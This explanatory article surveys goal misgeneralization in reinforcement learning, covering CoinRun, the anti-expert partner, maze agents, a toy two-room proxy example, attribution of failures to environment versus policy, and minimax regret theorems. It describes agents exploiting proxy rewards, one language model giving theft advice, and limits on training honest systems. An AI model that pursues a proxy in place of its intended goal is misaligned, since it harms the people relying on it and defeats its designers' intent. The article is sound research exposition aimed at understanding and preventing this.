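# Changed environments and more capable policies: two ways a proxy goal comes apart from the intended goal

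## What changes when an agent meets new states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer chooses the reward to express what the agent should achieve.

An agent can earn high reward throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a coin always lies against the far wall of a room, and the agent earns reward for taking it. "Get the coin" and "go to the far wall" then lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Going to the wall is a proxy for getting the coin, since the two have coincided so far but may not in the future. The problem appears only when the agent meets a situation in which the two goals require different actions.

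An agent can meet new states in two ways. Someone, or the course of events, can change the environment, for example by moving the coin. Or the environment can stay the same while the agent's own behaviour takes it somewhere new, because it has become more skilful or has run for longer. The results look much the same from outside, since in both cases a well-behaved system starts to behave badly. But the difference matters for finding the failure in advance. Testing a finished agent in many altered environments may reveal a proxy that fails when the coin moves, but it can miss one that fails only once the agent is good enough to reach states it has never been in.

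### States, actions and returns

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of six parts:

- a set of states, each a full account of how things stand at one moment (where the agent is, where the coin is);
- a set of actions;
- an initial-state distribution, which gives the chance of starting in each state;
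- the dynamics, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has taken a given action in a given state;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each pair of state and action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In many problems the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, so a full description also needs a rule that turns states into observations. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations. A run begins in a state drawn from the initial-state distribution. The agent uses the policy to choose an action, the dynamics produce the next state, and these two steps repeat. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ.

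There is another way to compute the return, and most of what follows rests on it. Count how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

This table of discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure. The expected return is the occupancy measure times the reward, summed over all pairs:

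J = Σ d(s, a) × R(s, a)

If an agent takes the coin in 70% of its runs, the coin pays 1 and there is no discounting, the coin contributes 0.70. (Some works, among them Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add up to one. It makes no difference to the argument.)

Now take two reward functions: the intended reward R, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy reward P, which agrees with it over the situations seen so far. Subtract one return from the other:

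J under P − J under R = Σ d(s, a) × [P(s, a) − R(s, a)]

If a policy never visits a state, any disagreement between the proxy and true rewards there has no effect on the policy's returns, so nobody watching the returns will notice it. Laidlaw and colleagues build this into their definition of a proxy, which requires only that the proxy and true reward correlate over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits, meaning the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy looked like a good stand-in. The two may diverge by any amount where the base policy rarely or never goes. A proxy can therefore stop tracking the intended reward without either function changing, if the occupancy measure puts weight on states and actions where they differ.

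### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

An agent can come to pursue a proxy goal in two ways. In reward misspecification, the training reward is itself a proxy, because the designer specified the wrong objective or a learned reward model is slightly inaccurate. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, but the agent competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both routes in terms of three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they train on, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Goal misgeneralization arises when the feedback is accurate but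 too limited to rule out other goals, and the agent learns one of those.

In principle, one can distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by checking how the training reward would score the bad behaviour. A misspecified reward would score it highly, so further training makes matters worse. In goal misgeneralization, the reward would score the behaviour poorly if it ever came up in training, so training in the new situation should help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that works only if the reward reliably favours the true goal in the situations where the proxy departs from it. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those situations too.

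In real systems, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was wrong or the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it saw mostly innocent questions in training, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who ranked its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may have preferred the answer with the advice. In that case the feedback was wrong and the model learned it correctly. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, which doesn't settle which explanation is right.

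When a policy fails in a new situation, it has often just stopped working competently rather than pursued the wrong goal. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tabulates benchmark results for a simulated running robot whose return fell from 5,751 to 901 when testers added random noise to its observations.

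*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations, distinguishes competent failures from other failures by comparing two probabilities. The first is how likely the agent's behaviour would be if it came from something that optimises a reward, and the second is how likely it would be if it came from an arbitrary fixed program. If the first probability is higher on average and the intended reward is low, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be able, perhaps after light tuning, to do what the designers intended in the new situation. Both tests are about behaviour, and neither requires a goal that is written down inside the network.

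How an agent acquired its proxy goal does not determine how the proxy diverges from the intended goal. Once an agent competently pursues P, either a changed environment or greater capability can lead it to states where P and R disagree. Many of the well-known examples pair a correct reward with a changed environment, or a faulty reward with an agent that becomes capable enough to exploit it, but the other two combinations are also possible.

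### Two shifts, defined by what stays fixed

An exogenous shift is a change, not caused by the agent's policy, in the initial states, the dynamics or the observations. Researchers can study one by holding the policy fixed and changing the environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this with "levels". Each level fixes where a run starts and what its dynamics are, and a shift means that how often each level occurs differs between training and deployment.

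A policy-induced shift is a change in the states an agent meets, caused by the agent's own behaviour while the environment's rules stay fixed. It can happen because training has produced a different policy, or because the same policy runs long enough to reach states that shorter runs did not. Shah and colleagues call this an "agent-induced" shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses a similar term, "auto-induced distributional shift", for changes caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. Its main example is a content recommender that changes its own mix of users.

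Wibowo and colleagues do not count it as a distributional shift when an agent sees different states only because it has learned. They reserve the term for a change in one of five mechanisms: initial states, observations, dynamics, rewards, or the way hardware and software carry out the policy. Obstacles that move one cell per step are not a shift under this definition unless the rule for their movement changes, even though the agent sees something different at every step. This is partly a dispute about terminology, but it affects testing. A tester who checked all five mechanisms would have a thorough check for exogenous shifts but no test for what a better policy might reach in an unchanged environment.

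How a case is classified also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the agent and the state. If the tastes of the recommender's users are part of the environment's rules, those rules change as the users do. If the tastes are part of the state, the rules stayed the same and the policy changed the state. Random errors in movement raise the same problem. Wibowo and colleagues treat noise that enters after the policy has chosen its action as part of the dynamics, so a robot has undergone an exogenous shift if it slips less because someone dried the floor, but not if it slips less because it has learned to walk.

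An experiment in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) is a borderline case. An agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end. It receives +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a small penalty per step. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so its location indicates the colour and it no longer needs to remember the signal. The experimenters then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide from one path to the other. The average return dropped because agents that had slid onto the other path could no longer choose the right goal. The shift is exogenous, since the ice changed the dynamics. Yet the policy itself had created the correlation that failed, and an agent that left its usual path in the original maze could have reached the same states without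 the ice.

### Two rooms and one proxy

A small example shows how each shift can make the same agent fail at the intended goal. An entrance hall opens onto two rooms. Room A has a coin at its far wall and takes one correct action to cross. Room B is empty and takes five. The intended reward is 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 1 for reaching the far wall of room A and 2 for reaching the far wall of room B. Any error ends the run with no reward, and there is no discounting.

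The agent chooses the room with the higher expected proxy reward, given how often it makes mistakes. The agent, not the floor, causes these mistakes, so its error rate measures its capability. With an error rate e, room A is worth 1 − e and room B is worth 2 × (1 − e)⁵. At a 30% error rate, A is worth 0.70 and B is worth 2 × 0.168, or about 0.34. The agent goes to A and takes the coin on the way, which also earns it 0.70 under the intended reward, so a designer watching it would see nothing wrong.

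| Error rate | Proxy return from A | Proxy return from B | Room chosen | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.34 | A | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 | A | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.89 | B | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.18 | B | 0 |

The two rooms are worth the same when 1 − e = 2 × (1 − e)⁵, or (1 − e)⁴ = ½, which gives an error rate of about 16%. Every gain in skill up to that point raises the intended return, which climbs from 0.70 to 0.84. Once the error rate falls below that point, the intended return drops to zero. The proxy return passes through 0.84 without a jump and then rises faster than before, so anyone who monitored only the proxy would see improvement.

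Better skill did harm only by making a new choice worthwhile. If the 10% agent had kept going to room A, it would have earned 0.90 under both rewards. Its regret, the gap between its return and the best return achievable at its level of skill, is the full 0.90.

The switching point depends on how much the proxy over-rewards room B. If the reward for B were 1.2 instead of 2, the agent would not switch until its error rate fell to about 4.5%. If it were 5, the agent with a 30% error rate would already prefer B (0.84 against 0.70), and the designer would have seen the problem from the start. This creates a selection effect, because designers fix proxies early when the bad options are easy to reach, and the proxies that remain in use tend to be those whose bad options are still too hard for the agent.

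*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when an agent plans with an internal model of its environment, improving that model can make things worse if the agent's model of the reward is biased, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

Suppose the 30% agent's skill stays the same, but the coin moves from room A to the hall, one correct action from the entrance. The intended reward function still rewards getting the coin, but reaching the far wall of room A now earns only the proxy reward. The agent's expected proxy return is still 0.70 in A and 0.34 in B, so it goes to A and reaches the wall as often as before. Its intended return falls to 0, although it had the skill to get 0.70 by fetching the coin from the hall. Putting the coin back would restore the intended return, but it would not help the 10% agent, because the coin never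 moved in that case.

### Dividing the blame when both change

In practice a new version of a system often arrives together with new conditions of use. It is then tempting to ask how much of a failure came from the environment and how much from the policy. Write d(policy, environment) for the occupancy measure of a given policy in a given environment. The total change splits into two parts:

d(new, new) − d(old, old) = [d(old, new) − d(old, old)] + [d(new, new) − d(old, new)]

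The first bracket changes the environment under the old policy. The second changes the policy within the new environment. The sum is exact. But one can equally well change the policy first:

d(new, new) − d(old, old) = [d(new, old) − d(old, old)] + [d(new, new) − d(new, old)]

This split is also exact, but its parts generally differ from those of the first. Multiplying every term by R turns both lines into splits of the intended return, so we can use the two rooms to show how much the answers can differ. The third row below adds a variant in which the coin stays in room A and the door to room B is locked.

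| Intended return | 30% agent | 10% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in A, both doors open | 0.70 | 0 |
| Coin in the hall, both doors open | 0 | 0 |
| Coin in A, door to B locked | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Suppose the coin moves to the hall and the agent's error rate drops from 30% to 10% at the same time. The return falls by 0.70. Whichever change is made first, the moved coin or the better policy, accounts for the whole loss, and the other adds nothing to it.

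Next suppose that the door to B starts out locked and opens just as the agent improves. The return again falls from 0.70 to 0, but how much of the fall is due to each change depends on which change we make first. If we open the door first, the return stays at 0.70, and the more capable policy then accounts for the whole fall to 0. If we change the policy first, the return rises to 0.90, and opening the door then lowers it to 0.

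Statisticians who compare groups or forecasts know this problem well. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that replacing inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole difference between two forecasts, but the order of the replacements can materially change each input's share. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) finds that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion of a standard method for explaining differences between populations. A common remedy, which *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) adopts, is to average each change's share over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint result among contributors. In the moved-coin case, it assigns 0.35 to each change.

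Undoing only one of the changes would recover nothing, rather than 0.35. The 10% agent still goes to B if the coin is returned to room A, and the old policy, if restored, still walks to a wall with no coin. It therefore seems better to follow *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) and report the interaction separately, as a joint effect that belongs to neither factor. In the locked-door case, opening the door alone changes the return by 0, better skill alone adds 0.20, and combining them adds an interaction of −0.90, which accounts for the whole loss.

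The difficulty comes from summing over many possible runs. For any single run, the new probability divided by the old is a factor for the dynamics times a factor for the policy, with a further factor if the initial states differ. Wibowo and colleagues take this formula from research on learning from recorded data. The order of the changes does not matter in it. But an occupancy measure sums these products over all runs, and that sum cannot be separated into an environment share and a policy share.

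Work on agents that train partly inside a learned model of their environment meets the same two sources of error, the model's mistakes and the changing policy. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps two separate terms for the gap between the model and the real environment, one measured under the policy before an update and one under the policy after it. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoid the question of order by proving a worst-case bound. Let ε_m limit how far the model's dynamics differ from the real ones, let ε_π limit how far the policy has moved between updates, and let r_max be the largest reward. Then the real return falls short of the return in the model by at most

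2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

The bound has a separate term for each source, but each term limits how much loss that source could cause and doesn't measure how much it did cause. The limits are also high. With γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and both differences at only 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 5.8 out of a maximum possible return of 10. Janner and colleagues themselves call the analysis overly pessimistic.

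Finding out what went wrong in a particular case therefore requires results for both the old and the new policy in both the old and the new environment. Developers usually have results for the old policy in the old environment and the new policy in the new one. To get the other two, they need to run deliberate experiments, so they have to keep the old policy and a working copy of the old environment. An experiment that changes only the environment or only the policy avoids the problem, because the part due to the other is then zero, whichever is counted first.

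## CoinRun and the misleading partner: the environment changes and the policy does not

The first experiments on goal misgeneralization, from 2021 and 2022, froze a trained policy and then changed the initial states, the dynamics or the observations. The agents were small; a CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. Later work has complicated some of the findings.

### A coin that moves

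CoinRun is a platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

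*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and gave exact rates. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. A script that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

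Shah and colleagues found the same failure with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible at test time, the agent's rewards hardly changed, so it had been collecting coins by luck. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

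A little variety in training was enough to prevent most of the failures. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of their usual 100,000, and the agents became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position in every level, placing it 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. Their agent then found coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, the agent could no longer guarantee the reward by running to the end and had to go for the coin.

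It is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

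The number of objects can also change, rather than their position. In a third game, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collection was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards. Collecting every key lost the agent little reward in training because keys were scarce there.

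Later researchers looked for remedies that don't require the designer to anticipate the moved coin. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 test levels without any reward. Their method then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person chose between them. After 100,000 further training steps on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although Armstrong and colleagues present the method as a solution to the CoinRun problem. The method is also proprietary to the company Aligned AI, which makes the result hard to check.

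*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses CoinRun to study agents that can ask a supervisor for help. The agent asks when some measure of its uncertainty is high, and the experimenters track its performance against the share of steps on which it asks. This approach depends on the moved coin making the agent uncertain, but a policy that has never had to locate the coin could be as confident as before.

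Adding training levels works in CoinRun because the reward function has access to the coin's position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the designers lack the equivalent information. An AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want honest answers, including answers about sunshine, which the reports do not measure. They can reward only answers they can check, and on those questions a system that answers honestly earns the same reward as one that gives the answer people would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The developers cannot add the equivalent of a level with a moved coin, because they would not know how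 to score it.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

Other actors are part of the dynamics of an agent's environment, because how they move helps determine the next state. Shah and colleagues changed how another actor moved for MEDAL-ADR, an agent that another team had trained to learn by watching others. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres, which it must visit in an order that differs from run to run. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and dropped out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone. Following the partner never earned reward in itself, although a secondary training objective made the network predict the partner's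 position.

At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner for the whole run with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and earned a total well below zero, far worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by acting at random or doing nothing.

The agent could have detected the problem, because its observations included its past rewards. But the network's weights were fixed by this point, so a negative reward was only another input and did not change the policy. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had no occasion to learn to stop following it after a loss. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so it would learn to copy selectively.

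The harm was greater than in CoinRun because the partner always goes to a wrong sphere, so following it is close to the worst thing the agent can do. An agent that followed the partner less skillfully would have lost less. In CoinRun, running to the right has little to do with getting the coin once the coin moves, but the agent still picks up many coins by accident.

A change in the dynamics also helped show what the CoinRun agents had learned. Moving the coin does not distinguish "go right" from "go to the end wall", since both goals take the agent past the coin to the same place. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agents passed through it and kept going right all 114 times they reached it.

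The agents consisted of an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall. Over 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to predict reward near the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, a mismatch nobody could have noticed in ordinary levels.

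### Flipped views and repainted objects

Changes to the observations had a different effect. When Shah and colleagues flipped MEDAL-ADR's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In slides on CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues use a change in the contrast of the agent's view as their example of a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skills instead of using them for the wrong goal.

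In some environments, a change in observations cannot separate two goals. If the coin always lies against the end wall, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the wall" earn the same reward in every state the agent can reach, so every policy has the same return under both. An unfamiliar image on the screen may lower both returns, but only by the same amount.

If the proxy and intended rewards differ in a state the agent can reach, a change in what the agent sees can lead it there. Suppose a maze always contains a yellow cheese, which earns the reward, and a red gem, which doesn't. The agent may have learned to go to whatever is yellow. If so, it will navigate skilfully to the gem when someone swaps only the two colours on the screen. It can still find its way because the rest of the image is unchanged, whereas flipping the view or changing the contrast would alter the whole image.

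Clearer observations could have the same effect as greater skill. In the earlier two-room example, the agent left the coin in room A for the empty room B when its error rate fell from 30% to 10%. Suppose a dirty camera lens caused the extra errors, and someone cleans it. If the agent can tell that its view has improved, it will switch to room B.

Langosco and colleagues tested something similar to the swapped colours in another maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The experiment also introduced a new object, so it was not purely a change in observations. If the designer wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but its training gave it no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered.

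Later work questioned whether such agents have a general preference for colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on more than 10 million runs. They concluded that each agent learned to detect its target through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents trained by the same procedure but with different random seeds could end up with different preferences.

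Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained on two targets also kept some attraction to features of the first.

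Each of the 108 agents had a different training history, so any one agent's preference could be an accident of its random seed, but the overall tendency towards shape is harder to explain that way. It seems a changed appearance can separate two goals, but which one the agent pursues depends on details of its training that a designer would not normally examine.

### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

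The difference between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal is easy to see in a video of a run, but harder to define. Langosco and colleagues' test, introduced earlier, compares how well an "agent" that pursues some reward function R and a "device" d, a fixed program, explain a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Each explanation needs a prior η, which gives the plausibility of each reward function or device before anyone has seen the behaviour:

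p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

If the test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is the larger of the two on average, we can also infer which goal the policy seems to have, because the probability of each R given the run is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. They used scripts to generate four kinds of run and allowed any accessible square to be the goal. A lower number in the two middle columns means that the run is more probable under that explanation.

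| Run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent goes straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, agent wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly identifies the wandering run as a capability failure. But this is an easy test, because Langosco and colleagues wrote the scripts to imitate clear cases and included the right goals in the prior. The agent that follows its partner would be harder to classify, because it heads for a moving target and a prior containing only fixed squares might miss that goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are generally hard to write down and that the sums soon become too large to compute.

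An agent that goes to the old place and one that goes to the new place both count as agents with a probability of 0.9999. Only the requirement of low reward distinguishes the failure from the success, and the definition does not specify how low the reward has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and add that Shah and colleagues show how a random policy performs against the anti-expert but do not specify a reference value either.

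The assessment of an agent can depend on the reference value used. Compared with the best achievable return, the CoinRun agent and the partner-following agent both do badly, but so does an agent with the right goal and poor skills. Marklund and colleagues prefer to compare against the return if nobody deployed the agent, which is zero in both games. By that standard, the partner-following agent does harm, while the CoinRun agent, which gets the coin in 59% of levels, does some good. Marklund and colleagues object to using a random policy as the reference because random actions are almost harmless in some environments and could be very destructive in others.

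Making the coin invisible tests more directly whether the coin affects what the agent does, which none of these comparisons shows. If the agent's return stays the same, whether high or low, the coin was not guiding the agent.

Shah and colleagues' further condition is that the agent could achieve the intended goal with much less tuning than training from scratch would take. The CoinRun agent probably meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues' extra training was only a two-thousandth as long as the original training, and it raised the share of coins collected from 59% to 72%, though it is unclear whether 72% counts as doing the task well. It is less certain that the agent with the misleading partner meets the condition. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, but to visit the spheres correctly beside an anti-expert, it would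 also have to work out the order from its own rewards.

The condition helps with doubtful cases. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a room with lava to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, which the thesis calls goal misgeneralization. But this could equally be a capability failure, like that of the agent with the flipped view. To show that the learned goal was at fault, the experimenters would have to show that the agent reliably reaches the old corner, or some other identifiable target, and that light tuning could redirect it. The CoinRun agent that jumps against the wall is also stuck, but in the place where the proxy would lead it.

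Some later definitions avoid the phrase "low reward". Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent misgeneralizes if it behaves like a maximiser of both rewards in the training environments, but only like a maximiser of the proxy in the test environments. This leaves open how close to a maximiser it has to be. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every possible change to the environment. This strict standard makes proofs possible, but it excludes the CoinRun agent, the best-known experimental example. That agent isn't optimal even for the goal of going right, since in some levels it stays on the left and never gets past the monsters.

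For experiments, it is more practical to measure the return under both the proxy and the intended reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this in their work on minimax regret training, which gives extra weight to levels where the agent falls far short of the best return. They never train on the proxy reward, so a high proxy return in levels where the two goals conflict suggests that the agent has kept its skills and is using them for the wrong goal. This method requires writing down the proxy, which they found difficult in the game with keys and chests, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying instead. At most three chests were within reach in the levels where the goals conflict, so an agent with more than three keys had probably learned to value the keys themselves.

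## The cheese maze: how rare training levels decide which goals survive

In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at going for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how rare such levels can be before a proxy goal survives training, and whether a different training objective can make up for their rarity. They prove two theorems and test them on simulated mice in mazes.

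### Levels that separate the two goals

The main example is a variant of the earlier cheese maze. The mouse gets the intended reward for reaching the cheese and the proxy reward for reaching the top left corner. Each layout of walls, cheese and starting position is a level, and a shift changes only how often each level occurs. The mouse sees the whole maze, so its policy can behave differently in each level. For the first theorem, returns range from 0 to 1.

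Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by what can happen when an agent pursues the proxy perfectly:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy reward is also optimal for the intended reward.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy reward falls short of the best intended return by more than C.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both the cheese and the corner, it can go to the corner and stay there, which earns the full proxy return and no intended return.

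Whether a level is distinguishing can depend on its walls as well as the position of the cheese. When walls seal off the cheese, every policy has an intended return of zero, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. When walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy has a proxy return of zero, so all policies are optimal for the proxy. Some of them avoid the cheese, which makes the level distinguishing, although a mouse with the proxy goal might still eat the cheese by chance.

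Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with α smaller than β and the remaining levels non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change in share a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The worrying case has α near zero and β near one, so the mouse almost never encounters a level where the two goals require different behavior until it is deployed.

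### How a proxy policy passes training

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected return over the training levels. In practice it never quite reaches the maximum, so the analysis assumes that training can produce any policy whose expected return on those levels is within ε of the best. A smaller ε means more thorough optimization.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its intended return there is more than βC below the best possible.

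To prove this, we can build the policy level by level, because it sees which level it is in. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition loses nothing. In training, it can lose at most 1 on a share α of the levels, so its total loss is at most α and it passes. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its total loss is more than βC.

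Suppose one training level in a hundred is distinguishing (α = 0.01), nine in ten deployment levels are (β = 0.9), the proxy costs more than 0.8 in each, and training gets within 0.02 of the best return. Then:

- the loss in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02;
- the loss in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

A designer who sees a training return 0.01 below the maximum can't tell from that number whether the mouse takes slightly too long in every maze or ignores the cheese in one maze out of a hundred.

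The 0.72 is a shortfall from the best possible return, which isn't necessarily a measure of harm. Marklund and colleagues compare a result with deploying no agent, and by that standard a mouse that sits in the corner does no harm. When a result is worse than deploying no agent, they measure how catastrophic it is by how far it falls towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A loss of 0.72 could be anywhere on that scale, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

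The same policy loses more than 0.8 on one level in a hundred, so it loses more than αC = 0.008 on average in training. If ε is 0.008 or less, the policy fails and training must produce a different one. If ε is between 0.008 and 0.01, whether the policy passes depends on exactly how much it loses on the rare levels.

Better optimization therefore makes it harder for the proxy goal to survive training, as long as the training reward is correct. In the earlier two-room example, greater skill led the agent away from the coin because its proxy overvalued the empty room. Here the reward favours the cheese whenever the goals conflict, so every reduction in ε makes it harder for a policy to ignore the cheese. Excluding the policy in Theorem 1 requires the share of distinguishing levels to be at least ε/C, so halving ε halves the required share.

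Even with ε as small as 0.004, the mouse could still pursue the proxy in somewhat less than half of the distinguishing training levels, and deployment might consist mostly of levels like those. Levels that never occur in training don't constrain the policy. A mouse could learn to fetch the cheese from every place where it has appeared and still go to the corner when the cheese is somewhere new.

If α is zero, no amount of optimization helps, because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is exactly optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues prove a matching result in their own framework. If two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment, training that guarantees only optimal behaviour in those environments may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in others.

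Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Brown and Young found such tendencies in their maze agents. When an agent trained on one target and then on another with the same colour or shape, it came to value the shared feature more, and it valued the second target's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Two training runs with the same α and ε can therefore produce different goals.

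### Minimizing the worst-case regret

The weakness of expected return is that rare levels barely affect the average. Minimax expected regret uses the worst case instead. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best return any policy could get. For each policy, an "adversary" picks the distribution of levels that makes expected regret greatest, and training looks for the policy whose greatest expected regret is smallest.

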